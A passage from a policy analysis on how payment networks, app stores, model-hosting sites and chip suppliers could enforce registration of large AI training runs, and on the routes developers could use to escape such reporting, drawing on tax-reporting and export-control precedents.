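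Threatening to block a data centre's next chip purchase can also affect how it uses the chips it already has. Suppose a cloud company rents 5,000 H100s at $2.50 an hour each to a developer that refuses to register. At a 30 percent margin, it earns about $33 million a year from that customer. If the company plans to buy 20,000 newer chips and rent them at $4 an hour, it would earn about $210 million a year from them at the same margin, so it would rather drop the customer than lose the order. The November rule includes this kind of threat, in its warning of future export restrictions. The threat does not work on an owner that has no plans to buy more chips.

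Making chip supply depend on disclosure looks less effective when measured by the number of developers it reaches than by the amount of computing power it covers. An old cluster becomes a smaller part of the world total as new chips are added each year, but it does not get slower. A company that bought 10,000 H100s in 2023 can still complete a 10^25 FLOP run in about a month, and it may not need another licence until it wants to build something much larger.

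## Could payment networks, app stores or model-hosting sites enforce registration?

A developer that already owns enough chips can train a large model without further help from a cloud provider or chipmaker. But to earn money or win users, it usually needs a way to take payments and a place to offer the model. Card networks, app stores and websites that host models for download could each refuse a developer that had not registered. However, they deal with a model only when someone offers it to others, so they could not warn an authority of a training run in progress.

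### What happened when card networks acted

When a customer pays a website by card, the website's bank asks the customer's bank for approval through a network such as Visa or Mastercard. The network sets rules for the website's bank and can fine it or stop it from serving online merchants.

In a 2011 study, Damon McCoy and other computer scientists bought drugs, software and fake luxury goods advertised in spam to see who handled the money. Three banks took the payments for more than 95 percent of the spam the researchers had collected. A seller could replace a blocked web address within minutes for a few dollars. Replacing a bank could take weeks, and the old bank might keep more than $1 million that it had held back to cover refunds.

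Brand owners began using this weakness in late 2011. They bought counterfeit goods, traced the accounts that received the money and complained to the card networks. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) followed 40 groups of sellers for two years, using 676 orders and records of about 170 complaints. In all but a handful of cases, an account disappeared within 30 days of a complaint.

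Most of the sellers stayed in business. After 48 accounts that had drawn complaints went out of use, the researchers' next order went through a different bank in 33 cases and failed in ten, or 21 percent. The failure rate was 18 percent for accounts that had drawn no complaints. Sellers of counterfeit software did worse, and several closed down, because one large software company had complained about all of them and then about each new account they opened.

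The sellers who stayed in business adapted. Banks label each merchant with a code for its type of business. In 2010, about 90 percent of the drug payments had the right code, but after Visa classed the codes for drug sales as high-risk, almost 70 percent had the wrong one, with pills labeled as cosmetics or groceries. One software seller took payments through the account of a Spanish car-rental agency. Two others kept their banks by dropping the products of the company that had complained, since only a brand's owner could object to counterfeits. By 2016, according to McCoy (2016), payment processors working with such sellers had built systems to filter out investigators' test purchases.

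A registration rule would avoid some of these problems. Anyone could see that a developer was missing from a public register, so a complaint would not depend on a brand owner or a test purchase. A developer competing with Google for users also could not change its name every month, as a counterfeiter can. However, the standard codes do not separate AI from other software, so the card networks would have to create a new code or find the AI developers themselves.

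### Gambling, adult videos and games

The closest American precedent for a law that works through payment companies is the Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act of 2006, which made them adopt procedures for blocking payments to illegal gambling sites. Regulators took two years to write the rules and did not require full compliance until June 2010.

PartyGaming, then one of the largest online poker companies, left the American market as soon as the law passed. PokerStars and Full Tilt Poker stayed. In April 2011 prosecutors charged the founders of both with disguising players' payments as purchases of items such as jewellery and golf balls from non-existent shops.

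The gambling law also stopped lawful payments. It protected banks from lawsuits for blocking payments they reasonably believed were illegal, and regulators declined to publish a list of illegal sites. Many banks therefore refused all payments with a gambling code, and some still did so after New Jersey legalised online casinos in 2013. With a public register, payment companies could check which developers they could safely serve.

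Card networks can move much faster when they act on their own. On 4 December 2020 a *New York Times* column described videos of child sexual abuse on Pornhub, a large pornography site. Visa and Mastercard stopped payments to the site six days later. Four days after that, Pornhub took down every video from uploaders whose identity it had not verified, which was most of its collection. Mastercard later required banks that serve adult sites to make sure the sites verify the identity and age of everyone who uploads or appears in a video. This amounts to a worldwide private registration rule. It also worried lawful businesses. In August 2021 the subscription site OnlyFans announced a ban on explicit videos, which it blamed on its banks, but dropped the plan within a week.

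In July 2025 an Australian campaign group, Collective Shout, pressed payment companies over video games that depicted rape and incest. Steam, the largest store for computer games, removed hundreds of titles. Itch.io, a smaller store, hid all its adult games from search without warning their makers. Mastercard said it had not evaluated any game or required any restriction, but Steam's owner said payment processors had cited a Mastercard rule about harm to Mastercard's brand. The makers of lawful games had nobody to appeal to, because no company accepted responsibility for the decision.

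Stefan Savage, one of the spam researchers, told Krebs on Security that cutting off payments "doesn't require a judge, a law-enforcement officer" or advanced security skills. That explains both the speed of these cutoffs and their overreach. The chapter *Revenue Chokepoints* warns that large payment companies may hurt lawful sites, by accident or on purpose, because they are free to call content inappropriate. A rule that depended only on whether a developer appeared on an official list would leave these companies less room for judgement.

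### China's filing system

China already makes companies file their AI services before offering them to the public, and makes app stores check that they have. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect in August 2023. Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing for services with "public opinion attributes or the capacity for social mobilization" (CYRILLA translation). An earlier draft would have required an assessment of every public service, according to the Library of Congress (2023), but the final wording still covers most public chatbots.

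App stores got their role from an earlier set of rules on synthetic media, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022). Article 13 requires them to check that an app that generates synthetic media has completed its assessment and filing, and to refuse, suspend or remove it if it breaks the rules. Since September 2025, labelling rules have also required stores to ask each developer whether its app generates content with AI.

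The Cyberspace Administration of China had accepted filings for 1,245 generative AI services by 31 October 2026, according to its *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Local offices had registered another 955 apps and features built on models that others had filed. At the end of 2025 the totals were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). An app must prominently display the name of the model it uses and its filing or registration number, so that a store or a user can look it up.

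The authorities learn much more than the public does. A company submits a report on its own safety tests, its list of blocked keywords, its test questions and its rules for labelling training data. The published list gives little beyond the service, company, location and filing number. The safety tests mostly concern what a model says, including whether it will produce politically forbidden content. Beijing has cut the average filing time to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026).

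Enforcement has come in campaigns, including a four-month one that began in April 2026 and listed unfiled models among its targets. In its first phase, officials dealt with more than 14,000 websites, apps, AI agents and other products, according to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026). In the first phase of the previous year's campaign, they dealt with about 3,500, according to MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator cracks down on AI-technology misuse in new initiative*. Both totals include products with other faults, such as missing labels, so they do not show how many services had failed to file.

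Enforcement campaigns in China suggest that many products reached users without a proper check. During the 2026 campaign, Huawei added a special review of filings and labels to its app store, more than three years after the rule requiring stores to check took effect. In 2025, Shanghai officials had about 2,700 AI agents taken down in a campaign that also covered social media and shopping platforms, according to TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025). A user can create an agent on such a platform in minutes without dealing with an app store.

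The Interim Measures also deliberately exclude research and models that companies use without offering them to the public, so a company can train a very large model without filing anything until it opens a public service. The 1,245 filings include many small services because the measures set no compute threshold, and one developer may have filed several.

Foreign companies comply if they want Chinese customers. Apple removed about 100 ChatGPT-style apps from its Chinese store in August 2023, shortly before the measures took effect. Filing has since been completed for Apple's own AI features on tablets and laptops, according to a November headline carried by Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026). The Chinese government can also block foreign websites, so an unfiled service cannot easily reach users through a browser instead. Most democracies would be reluctant to block websites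 in this way.

### App stores elsewhere

Apple and Google control the main app stores on nearly all phones outside China. Both already ask organisations that publish apps for a D-U-N-S number, a nine-digit business identifier. Since February 2025 Apple has removed apps from its EU store if their developers have not stated whether they are traders, which Apple asks because of the EU's Digital Services Act. Traders must supply contact details that customers can see. Asking for an AI registration number would add one field to the forms developers already fill in.

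It would be harder for an app store to check that the registration number is true. Most AI apps send the user's question to a model on a server, and the store cannot see which model answers it. The maker of a photo editor could enter a well-known model's number and use a different model. To prevent this, each registered developer could give the authority a list of the apps it supplies, and the store could reject an app that was not on the list. Developers already know most of the app makers they supply because they bill them.

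Regulators have tried using app stores against DeepSeek. Italy's data protection authority opened an inquiry in January 2025, and the app disappeared from Apple's and Google's stores there within days. In South Korea, DeepSeek suspended downloads that February on the privacy regulator's advice and resumed them in late April after revising its privacy policy. In June, Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the app to both companies as illegal content, because she could not realistically enforce a fine in China. The law required the companies to consider her report but let them decide whether to remove the app.

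The Korean case suggests that losing new downloads can make a foreign developer answer questions. But DeepSeek's website and installed copies of its app still worked, so an app store can slow a developer's growth but cannot shut it out of a country. Google would also be checking its own competitors, so the rule should give it no discretion over which developers to admit.

### Sites that host models

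Some developers publish a model's weights, which lets anyone download and run the model. Most of them use Hugging Face, an American company whose site hosts more than two million models. To upload one, a person must accept the site's terms but needs little more than an email address. Uploaders can describe how they trained the model but don't have to. Downloaders can face stricter checks, because a publisher can require their contact details before giving them the files.

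China has begun to ask more of its hosting sites. An April notice from the Cyberspace Administration of China, translated in GMT8 Press' *The Cyberspace Administration of China deploys the special action*, listed open-source communities that did not check identities or review uploaded models and data. Officials had removed nine datasets by July, according to Xinhua.

A host could not check a separate registration number for each of two million models, and it would not need to. Most uploads are modified copies of a much smaller number of original models, and the site already has a field for naming the original. A copy could carry the original model's number. For originals, the host needs a way to find those that may be above the threshold. Training compute is roughly

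FLOP ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*,

where *N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. The host can count the weights in the files but cannot see *D*. If it assumes 15 trillion tokens, about what recent large open models have used, a model reaches 10^25 FLOP at

10^25 ÷ (6 × 1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 110 billion weights.

The site could ask anyone uploading an original model larger than that for a number. For a threshold of 10^23 FLOP, the same calculation gives a cutoff of about 1.1 billion weights, which would include models small enough to run on a phone.

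The test would sometimes flag a model whose training fell below the threshold. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its main training run therefore took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold, which its publisher could easily explain. The test would also miss a smaller model that crossed the threshold because it was trained on far more text.

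A developer that doesn't want to register can publish elsewhere. Mistral released its first model in 2023 through peer-to-peer file sharing, which needs no host, and someone had leaked an early Meta model the same way a few months before. A registration rule for hosting sites therefore cannot keep a model from the public. But most developers that give a model away want people to notice and use it, so many would probably register to stay on the main hosting site. An authority would already know of most of these developers, so it would mainly gain facts they don't publish, such as how much compute they used.

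Card networks have no influence over free downloads because there is no payment to process. In 2025, Itch.io restored free adult games while it was still negotiating with payment companies over paid ones.

### Bank transfers and models that stay inside

Large companies often pay developers by bank transfer, so card networks don't handle the sale. Anthropic said in 2025 that businesses provided about 80 percent of its revenue. A bank could block transfers to an unregistered developer, as it does with companies under sanctions, but it sees only the payer, the payee, the amount and perhaps a reference. Cloud marketplaces are a better place to check registration. Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell other developers' models to business customers alongside their own, and they could require a registration number for each model they list.

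Payment networks, app stores and model-hosting sites have nothing to check when a developer keeps a model to itself. The developer can use the model to write code and do research for years without putting it in an app store, uploading it or charging anyone for it. In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both Anthropic and OpenAI hold models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

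Anthropic and OpenAI sell other models, so a government could make access to app stores conditional on disclosing every large model they have trained, released or not. That would give them a strong reason to comply, but the store could not check whether the list was complete. A cloud provider might be able to, because the training would have run on its chips. A laboratory with no product would not face this pressure. When Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, and two partners founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024, they said they would release nothing until they had built a safe superintelligence.

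### Which developers this adds

All 11 of the large developers counted for cloud reporting offer a model to the public or businesses through an app, a download or a cloud marketplace. Cloud reporting would have reached only the four that mainly rented their chips. Five of the other seven, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, are American companies that US law can reach directly, so checks on distribution would add little for them.

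Enforcing registration this way would mainly extend coverage to foreign developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, which train largely on their own chips but reach many users abroad through American app stores and hosting sites. Moonshot is in the same position if it rents from Chinese cloud companies, which have no reason to report to Brussels or Washington. So is a small developer in a country with no AI law that trains on an old cluster and then offers its model worldwide. An authority could identify these developers and ask about their training, but only after the model was finished.

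## Where would AI developers escape such a regime?

Each of the five ways people escaped tax reporting has an equivalent for AI developers. The table shows how many of the 11 large developers considered for cloud reporting could use each one if the United States and the EU required compute providers, chip sellers and distributors to report.

| Escape from tax reporting | Equivalent for an AI developer | Large developers that could use it |
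|---|---|---|
| Buying something that banks do not report | Spending compute on work that the threshold does not count | All 11, for some of their models |
| Owning the intermediary | Training in a data centre that the developer owns or finances | 7 |
| Moving to another country | Using chips and clouds outside American control | 3 (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot) |
| Taking on another identity | Using smuggled chips or companies that front for the real user | 3 (the same) |
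| Staying below the thresholds | Splitting runs, training over the internet, needing less compute | About 3 (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Mistral) |

### Spending compute on work that does not count

Legal thresholds were designed around pre-training, the long run in which a model learns to predict text from a very large collection. Developers then improve the model in other ways, such as fine-tuning it on a smaller, selected set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many problems and the developer adjusts its weights towards the attempts that succeeded. In distillation, a developer trains one model on a stronger model's answers. Some developers also train on synthetic data, which is text that another model wrote.

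The training steps after pre-training used to need little compute. DeepSeek reported that it cost $294,000 to turn its V3 model into R1, which reasons at length before answering. But when xAI presented Grok 4 in July 2025, it said the model had used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. If a developer used 8 × 10^24 FLOP for each, a law that counted only pre-training would miss the model, even though its total was 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

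Careful drafting closes most of this gap. California's law already counts compute used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes, and the recitals of the EU's AI Act mention fine-tuning and synthetic data.

Checking the count is harder, because much of reinforcement learning consists of the model writing attempts at tasks, which is the same operation as answering users' questions. In INTELLECT-2, a run that the start-up Prime Intellect spread over more than 800 machines, writing the attempts took four times as much compute as adjusting the weights, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). Software that looks for the pattern of training could mistake most of that work for serving customers. A provider should therefore report a customer's total chip-hours, regardless of use, and leave it to the authority to ask what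 they were for.

Distillation can take very little compute. In early 2025 Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned an open model from Alibaba on 1,000 problems with worked answers from a Google model. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, about seven chip-hours, which would cost less than $20 at $2.50 an hour. The resulting model, s1, beat OpenAI's o1-preview on competition mathematics. The first version of New York's RAISE Act to pass the legislature, in 2025, covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million. That is more than 250,000 times the estimated cost of training s1, so the bill would have missed it.

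The firm that sells access to the stronger model has a better chance of noticing the copying, because copying a model on a large scale takes a great many queries. Anthropic said in February 2026 that the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had sent more than 16 million queries to its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A law could require sellers of model access to report customers like these.

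Crypto-assets escaped tax reporting in the same way, and the first data on them will arrive 13 years after the CRS. An AI law could avoid such a delay by letting the regulator add new kinds of training to the count. The 11 large developers could then keep a few models out of the regime but would still be covered themselves, since most of them have probably trained another model above the threshold. Firms that build on other people's open models would escape more easily. Under the European Commission's guidelines, such a firm normally counts as the provider only if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original model. For a model of 10^25 FLOP, a third of the compute costs about $6 million in rented chips.

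### Owning or financing the provider

Seven of the 11 developers train mainly on chips that they or their parent companies own, so no outside provider can report them. A developer can also rent chips from a company that depends on it. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, installed Nvidia servers in South-East Asian data centres and rented them to Chinese customers. Its dealings with Alibaba show how close such a relationship can become.

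Grunewald (2026) explains in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that Alibaba reportedly lent Megaspeed money and took its Malaysian business as security. In *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny*, Cheong and Liang (2026) trace the financing through subsidiaries in Singapore and Malaysia. Reuters also reviewed Megaspeed's internal records, as described in AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026). Megaspeed's largest transactions with Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore, include a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems and a $1.52 billion order for 440.

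A provider with one customer that large has a strong commercial reason to protect it. An ownership check would probably have missed the link, because Alibaba appears in these reports as a lender and a customer, not as a shareholder.

Legislators could treat a provider as captive if one customer supplies more than, say, half of its revenue or financing. CoreWeave would have met that test in 2024 because of its sales to Microsoft. The duty to report would then pass to the next independent firm, such as the chip seller or the building's owner. Bomare and Collin's proposal for shell banks works similarly, but governments have not adopted it, so there is no tax precedent for closing this gap.

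The five American companies that train on their own chips could not hide their existence, and they would struggle to hide a large data centre. A cluster of 100,000 H100s draws about 140 megawatts, so its grid connection and building permits would reveal it. The companies could still misreport the size or date of a training run, and probably only an employee, power meter readings or an inspection would reveal the error. Alibaba and DeepSeek could avoid disclosure more completely, because they can refuse to answer foreign authorities.

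### Using chips and clouds outside American control

American developers gain little by building data centres abroad, because a disclosure law can apply to a company wherever it operates, as FATCA applies to Americans' accounts abroad. Mistral also gains little by doing so, since EU law covers any model on the EU market. A developer has to do without American chips and Western customers to escape such a scheme entirely.

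Chinese chipmakers have made it easier to escape such a regime. Nvidia's share of the AI chips shipped for Chinese data centres fell to 34 percent in the first half of 2026 and Huawei's reached 28 percent, according to figures from the market research firm IDC in TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Nvidia shipped 678,000 chips, 44 percent fewer than a year earlier, while Huawei shipped 572,000, up from just over 300,000. 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) reports that T-Head, Alibaba's chip designer, had 7 percent, Cambricon 5 percent, Baidu's Kunlunxin 4 percent and Hygon 3 percent.

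Chip counts overstate the Chinese suppliers' share of computing power, because their chips are much weaker. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, with the computing power of 880,000 H100s. That is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's output, which will equal about 23 million H100s. A shortage of fast memory limits Huawei's production, and about a third of its 2026 chips rely on foreign memory that it stockpiled or smuggled. With Chinese-made memory alone, its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) reported that Nvidia still dominated the training of the most advanced models in July.

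Even so, a 4 percent leak matters more for counting developers than for counting compute. A training run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 3,200 H100s for 90 days, so a tenth of Huawei's 2026 output could in theory complete 27 such runs at once. The real number would be lower because Huawei's software is less mature and uses less of each chip's speed.

Much of China's computing power still depends on foreign suppliers. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has the equivalent of about 2.8 million H100s (with a range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million), about an eighth of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, which leaves out smuggled chips, estimates that Chinese companies owned a little over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Grunewald thinks that smuggled chips and chips rented abroad probably make up almost half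 of the compute China uses.

The American rule of November 2026 on remote access could reduce the share of computing power that Chinese developers rent. It would also give them more reason to buy from Huawei, and those that switched would no longer appear in any American supplier's records. Tax authorities largely closed the equivalent escape route by getting havens to join the Common Reporting Standard. An AI scheme without China would have to rely on app stores and model-hosting sites to report Chinese developers when they offer models abroad. Models that they use only at home would go unreported.

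### Smuggled chips and companies that front for others

Bank customers hid behind shell companies. In the chip trade, the equivalent is a little-known firm that orders chips for someone who isn't allowed to buy them or doesn't want to appear in the seller's records.

Megaspeed is the best-known suspected case. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips worth at least $4.6 billion between 2023 and November 2025, according to reports Grunewald collects. Late in 2025 Nvidia audited the company at the US government's request and found about 86,000 of the chips, but not the other 50,000. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips after visiting more warehouses, but gave no number. Nvidia told officials it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers.

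The records Reuters reviewed cover 110 contract approvals in 2024 and 2025, including $13.3 billion in contracts for Nvidia hardware subject to the controls on China. They show no hardware reaching China and do not identify who used the computing power. The Commerce Department asked for Nvidia's sales records in 2025, and the Justice Department then took over with a criminal investigation, according to The Express Tribune's *US investigating Alice Huang, Singapore's Megaspeed in Nvidia chip case* (2026). On 23 November 2026 the United States blacklisted both Megaspeed and Apex. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Alibaba says Apex never diverted chips.

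Nvidia was a poor choice to check on Megaspeed, one of its biggest customers in South-East Asia. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026 over reports that he had a relationship with Megaspeed's former head, though the company reinstated him 11 days later. Nvidia's top lawyer had also contacted the Commerce officials investigating Megaspeed to ask what was going on.

In the largest prosecution, US authorities charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro in March 2026 with smuggling AI servers to China. A Bangkok firm reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of them. Running those servers would have taken more than 100 megawatts, and all of Thailand's data centres have only a few hundred. In Singapore, the head of the cloud company Aperia has pleaded not guilty to running a smuggling operation. Grunewald also cites Chinese financing documents that list Moonshot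 as renting banned Nvidia servers inside China. The servers' owner, a drone distributor, got them through a subsidiary of an online liquor retailer. Moonshot says the documents are wrong.

Estimates of the total computing power smuggled to China vary widely. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combines two methods. One starts from prosecutions and press investigations and allows for undetected cases, which gives a median of about 530,000. The other multiplies the number of sellers on China's grey market by the volume each one handles, which gives a median of about 700,000.

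The first method depends heavily on a guess that outsiders detect about a quarter of the smuggling, a figure that Epoch AI took partly from research on tax evasion. It also depends on two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, which account for roughly 90 percent of the approximately 282,000 H100-equivalents covered by public allegations. If Nvidia did find all of Megaspeed's chips, the alleged total would drop to about 171,000.

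*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, gives a higher figure of more than 1.5 gigawatts for the restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China. If each H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that would be about 1.1 million H100s, and more computing power if many of the chips were newer. The figure is within Epoch AI's range and probably includes chips that arrived in 2026. It comes from supply-chain data that SemiAnalysis sells, so outsiders cannot check it.

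Nanos and colleagues publish trade statistics that can be checked. The server imports China records from Taiwan are worth 75 times the exports Taiwan records to China, mainly because Taiwan lists a shipment's first destination and China lists the country that made the goods. Legal servers also reach China through other countries. But the servers that came through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, which is the price of an AI server. Nanos and colleagues put the suspicious trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes a similar gap for 2024 and 2025, when China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia and Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports.

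Nvidia calls the smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled chips is about 3 percent of the world's AI chips, but about a third of China's computing power. That is enough for some 200 simultaneous 90-day training runs of 10^25 FLOP.

American enforcement has relied largely on companies' own compliance programmes, which have caught some diverted chips but have not stopped the diversion (Fortune, 2026). The November rule adds checks on who owns each customer. Sellers could also compare a customer's orders with its buildings and power supply, which would have raised questions about the Bangkok firm. An agency could compare the number of chips manufacturers have sold with the number data centres report.

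Banks still often fail to name the people behind shell companies, although the Common Reporting Standard (CRS) requires it. A chip scheme would probably do no better at first, because its inspectors would have to find physical goods in countries whose governments may not help. But smuggling chips hides training runs much better than it hides developers. Regulators already know about Moonshot and Alibaba, because both offer their models to the public.

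### Staying below the threshold

A developer that rents compute can split a training run among several providers, or between one year and the next, so that no provider sees the whole run. This works badly for the largest developers, because a run of 10^26 FLOP split equally among five providers still leaves each with 2 × 10^25, above the EU's threshold for systemic risk. It would work better for smaller developers such as Mistral or Moonshot.

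A single agency that added up the providers' reports would catch this if each provider's reporting limit were low enough. The number of providers that a developer would need in order to stay hidden is at least

chip-hours in the run ÷ reporting limit.

A run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 6.9 million H100 chip-hours. If providers reported every customer that used more than 500,000 chip-hours a year, a developer would have to split the run among 14 providers that did not share records or owners to avoid being reported. Honest customers would also be reported if they rented about 57 H100s all year. The agency should add up the compute used for each model over its whole development, because a developer could otherwise halve its annual total by splitting training evenly across two calendar years.

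American banks had to report cash deposits of more than $10,000, so customers split their money into smaller deposits, and in 1986 Congress made it a crime to do this to avoid the report. Under the CRS, banks add up a customer's balances in linked accounts, and the tax authority adds up the reports from different banks. If an AI agency used a common registration number to add up reports in the same way, few training runs above 10^25 FLOP would escape reporting by splitting alone.

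A more radical way to spread a run is to train over the internet. Thousands of computers, each too small to interest a regulator, could in principle train one model together. But chips in a data centre exchange results after every step, and home connections are too slow for this. Epoch AI calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek's V3 that way would take about 5,000 years over a connection with an upload speed of 60 megabits a second. Researchers reduce the communication needed by letting each computer work alone for longer and compressing what it sends. This wastes compute, and by a rough estimate a run on 10,000 computers would need six times as much as normal.

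By the end of 2025, the largest such runs had used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thousandth of the compute used to train the biggest models. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a March run, which trained a model with 72 billion weights, as the largest collaborative run to that date. About 20 participants, each with eight Nvidia B200 chips, trained the model on about 1.1 trillion tokens, according to Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026). That works out at about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, a twentieth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. No participant had more than a fortieth of the computing power that triggers the November chip rule.

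TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos' Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training* claims the record for a model with 100 billion weights. But the run used only 48 A100s, an older chip, which would need about 21 years at peak speed to reach 10^25 FLOP.

Epoch AI found that decentralised training runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, against fivefold for the largest models, and expects them not to catch up this decade. The legal thresholds are much closer than the frontier, however, because they are fixed. At its peak in 2020, Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, could have completed about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. A regulator could put the duty to register on whoever organises the run or publishes the model, as CARF does with whoever controls a crypto trading platform. An organiser recruiting strangers over the internet would find it hard to keep a run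 secret. None of the 11 large developers has a reason to train this way, since they can build data centres, which are more efficient.

Large companies do have a reason to link their own sites, because there may be no single place with enough electricity. *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt training run spread over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, though Epoch AI, which published it, expects companies to build larger single sites first. A rule that counts linked data centres together, as the November chip rule does, would cover such a run.

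The escape that needs no effort is better engineering. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that continued, a capability that takes 10^25 FLOP today would after *t* months take

10^25 × 2^(−*t*/8).

That gives 1.25 × 10^24 FLOP after two years, and a tenth of the original after about 27 months. DeepSeek's V3 used roughly 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and Moonshot's Kimi K2 used about 3 × 10^24, estimated by the same method. Both were among the best open models of their time. Most of the saving in compute comes from using only a few of the model's weights for each token.

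Even a small group can now train this way. Marin, an open research project that began at Stanford University and has ten full-time staff, started training a model in August 2026 with 535 billion weights, of which it uses 23 billion at a time (Hall, 2026, *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*). The run should take about three months and 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP on 11 Nvidia systems of 72 chips each, according to *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (虎嗅网, 2026). An earlier Marin model of the same kind trained 3.6 times faster than the project's older design, although the theoretical gain was 6.7 times. Marin publishes its code, data and results as it goes, but a developer that preferred secrecy could do the same work without reaching 10^25 FLOP.

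A money threshold in tax law catches more people as inflation raises their balances. A fixed compute threshold catches more developers as chips get cheaper, but the models that stay below it also become more capable each year. The European Commission can adjust its threshold and can classify a model below it as posing systemic risk. A reporting trigger based on rented chips would also help. Marin's 792 chips have a combined TPP of about 28 million, more than twice the limit in the November rule, so a provider applying that limit would report the customer even though the run stays below 10^25 FLOP. The CRS, which has no general exemption for small personal accounts, shows that a low threshold can work when each report costs little. A low threshold in AI would require a ten-person research project to register, as Google would.

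## Would reluctant governments go along?

Smuggled chips, captive data centres abroad and Chinese clouds go unreported unless the local government helps to find them. The United States got such help with bank accounts by threatening foreign banks' income. It could now try similar pressure through its control of the supply of the best AI chips, but some governments are better placed to refuse than they were in 2010.

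### How hubs give a state power

Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, explain how a state can turn its position in an economic network into power over other states. Money, data and goods tend to flow through a few well-connected firms, or hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub can collect the information that passes through it and can cut others off from the network. They call these the panopticon effect and the chokepoint effect.

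The state needs domestic laws and agencies that can compel the hub to obey, and these may let it collect data without letting it cut countries off, or the reverse. SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative, carries the messages that banks send each other about payments. As long as the United States and its allies agreed, they could read SWIFT's data and have it exclude a country's banks. The United States could collect data from American internet companies even without its allies' consent, but it had no institutions for making those companies cut off other countries.

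The United States has more power to restrict access to AI chips than to get information about AI development. The Commerce Department can block chip exports almost anywhere, but no federal law requires developers or cloud providers to report large training runs. FATCA combined the two powers by using the threat of exclusion to get information.

Using the threat too often weakens it. Suppose a country would lose *L* if Washington cut off its chips, and a weaker substitute would cost it an extra *S*. If it puts the chance of a cutoff at *p*, the substitute is worth paying for when

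*p* × *L* > *S*.

Suppose *L* is $10 billion and *S* is $1 billion. If the country sees a 5 percent chance of being cut off, its expected loss is $500 million, which is less than *S*, so it stays with American chips. If it then watches Washington cut off two neighbours and raises its estimate to 15 percent, the expected loss rises to $1.5 billion and it switches. Its data centres disappear from American suppliers' records, so the United States loses information about them as well as sales.

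Building a substitute is hard, though. When President Trump restored sanctions on Iran in 2018, France's finance minister protested that the United States was not the "economic policeman of the planet". The EU forbade its companies to comply with the sanctions, and three European governments set up a separate payment channel for trade with Iran. Large European companies left Iran anyway to protect their American business. The channel completed one transaction before its owners closed it in 2023.

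### Small financial centres and China

Banks in the Cayman Islands do most of their business in dollars, and dollar payments between foreign banks usually pass through New York. The Cayman government had nothing of similar value to withhold from the United States, so it signed a FATCA agreement.

China was in a stronger position even then. Chinese officials accepted the substance of a FATCA agreement in 2014. A decade later China had not signed it, but the US Treasury had spared Chinese banks the penalty anyway. China did join the CRS, which gives it data on its own residents' money abroad.

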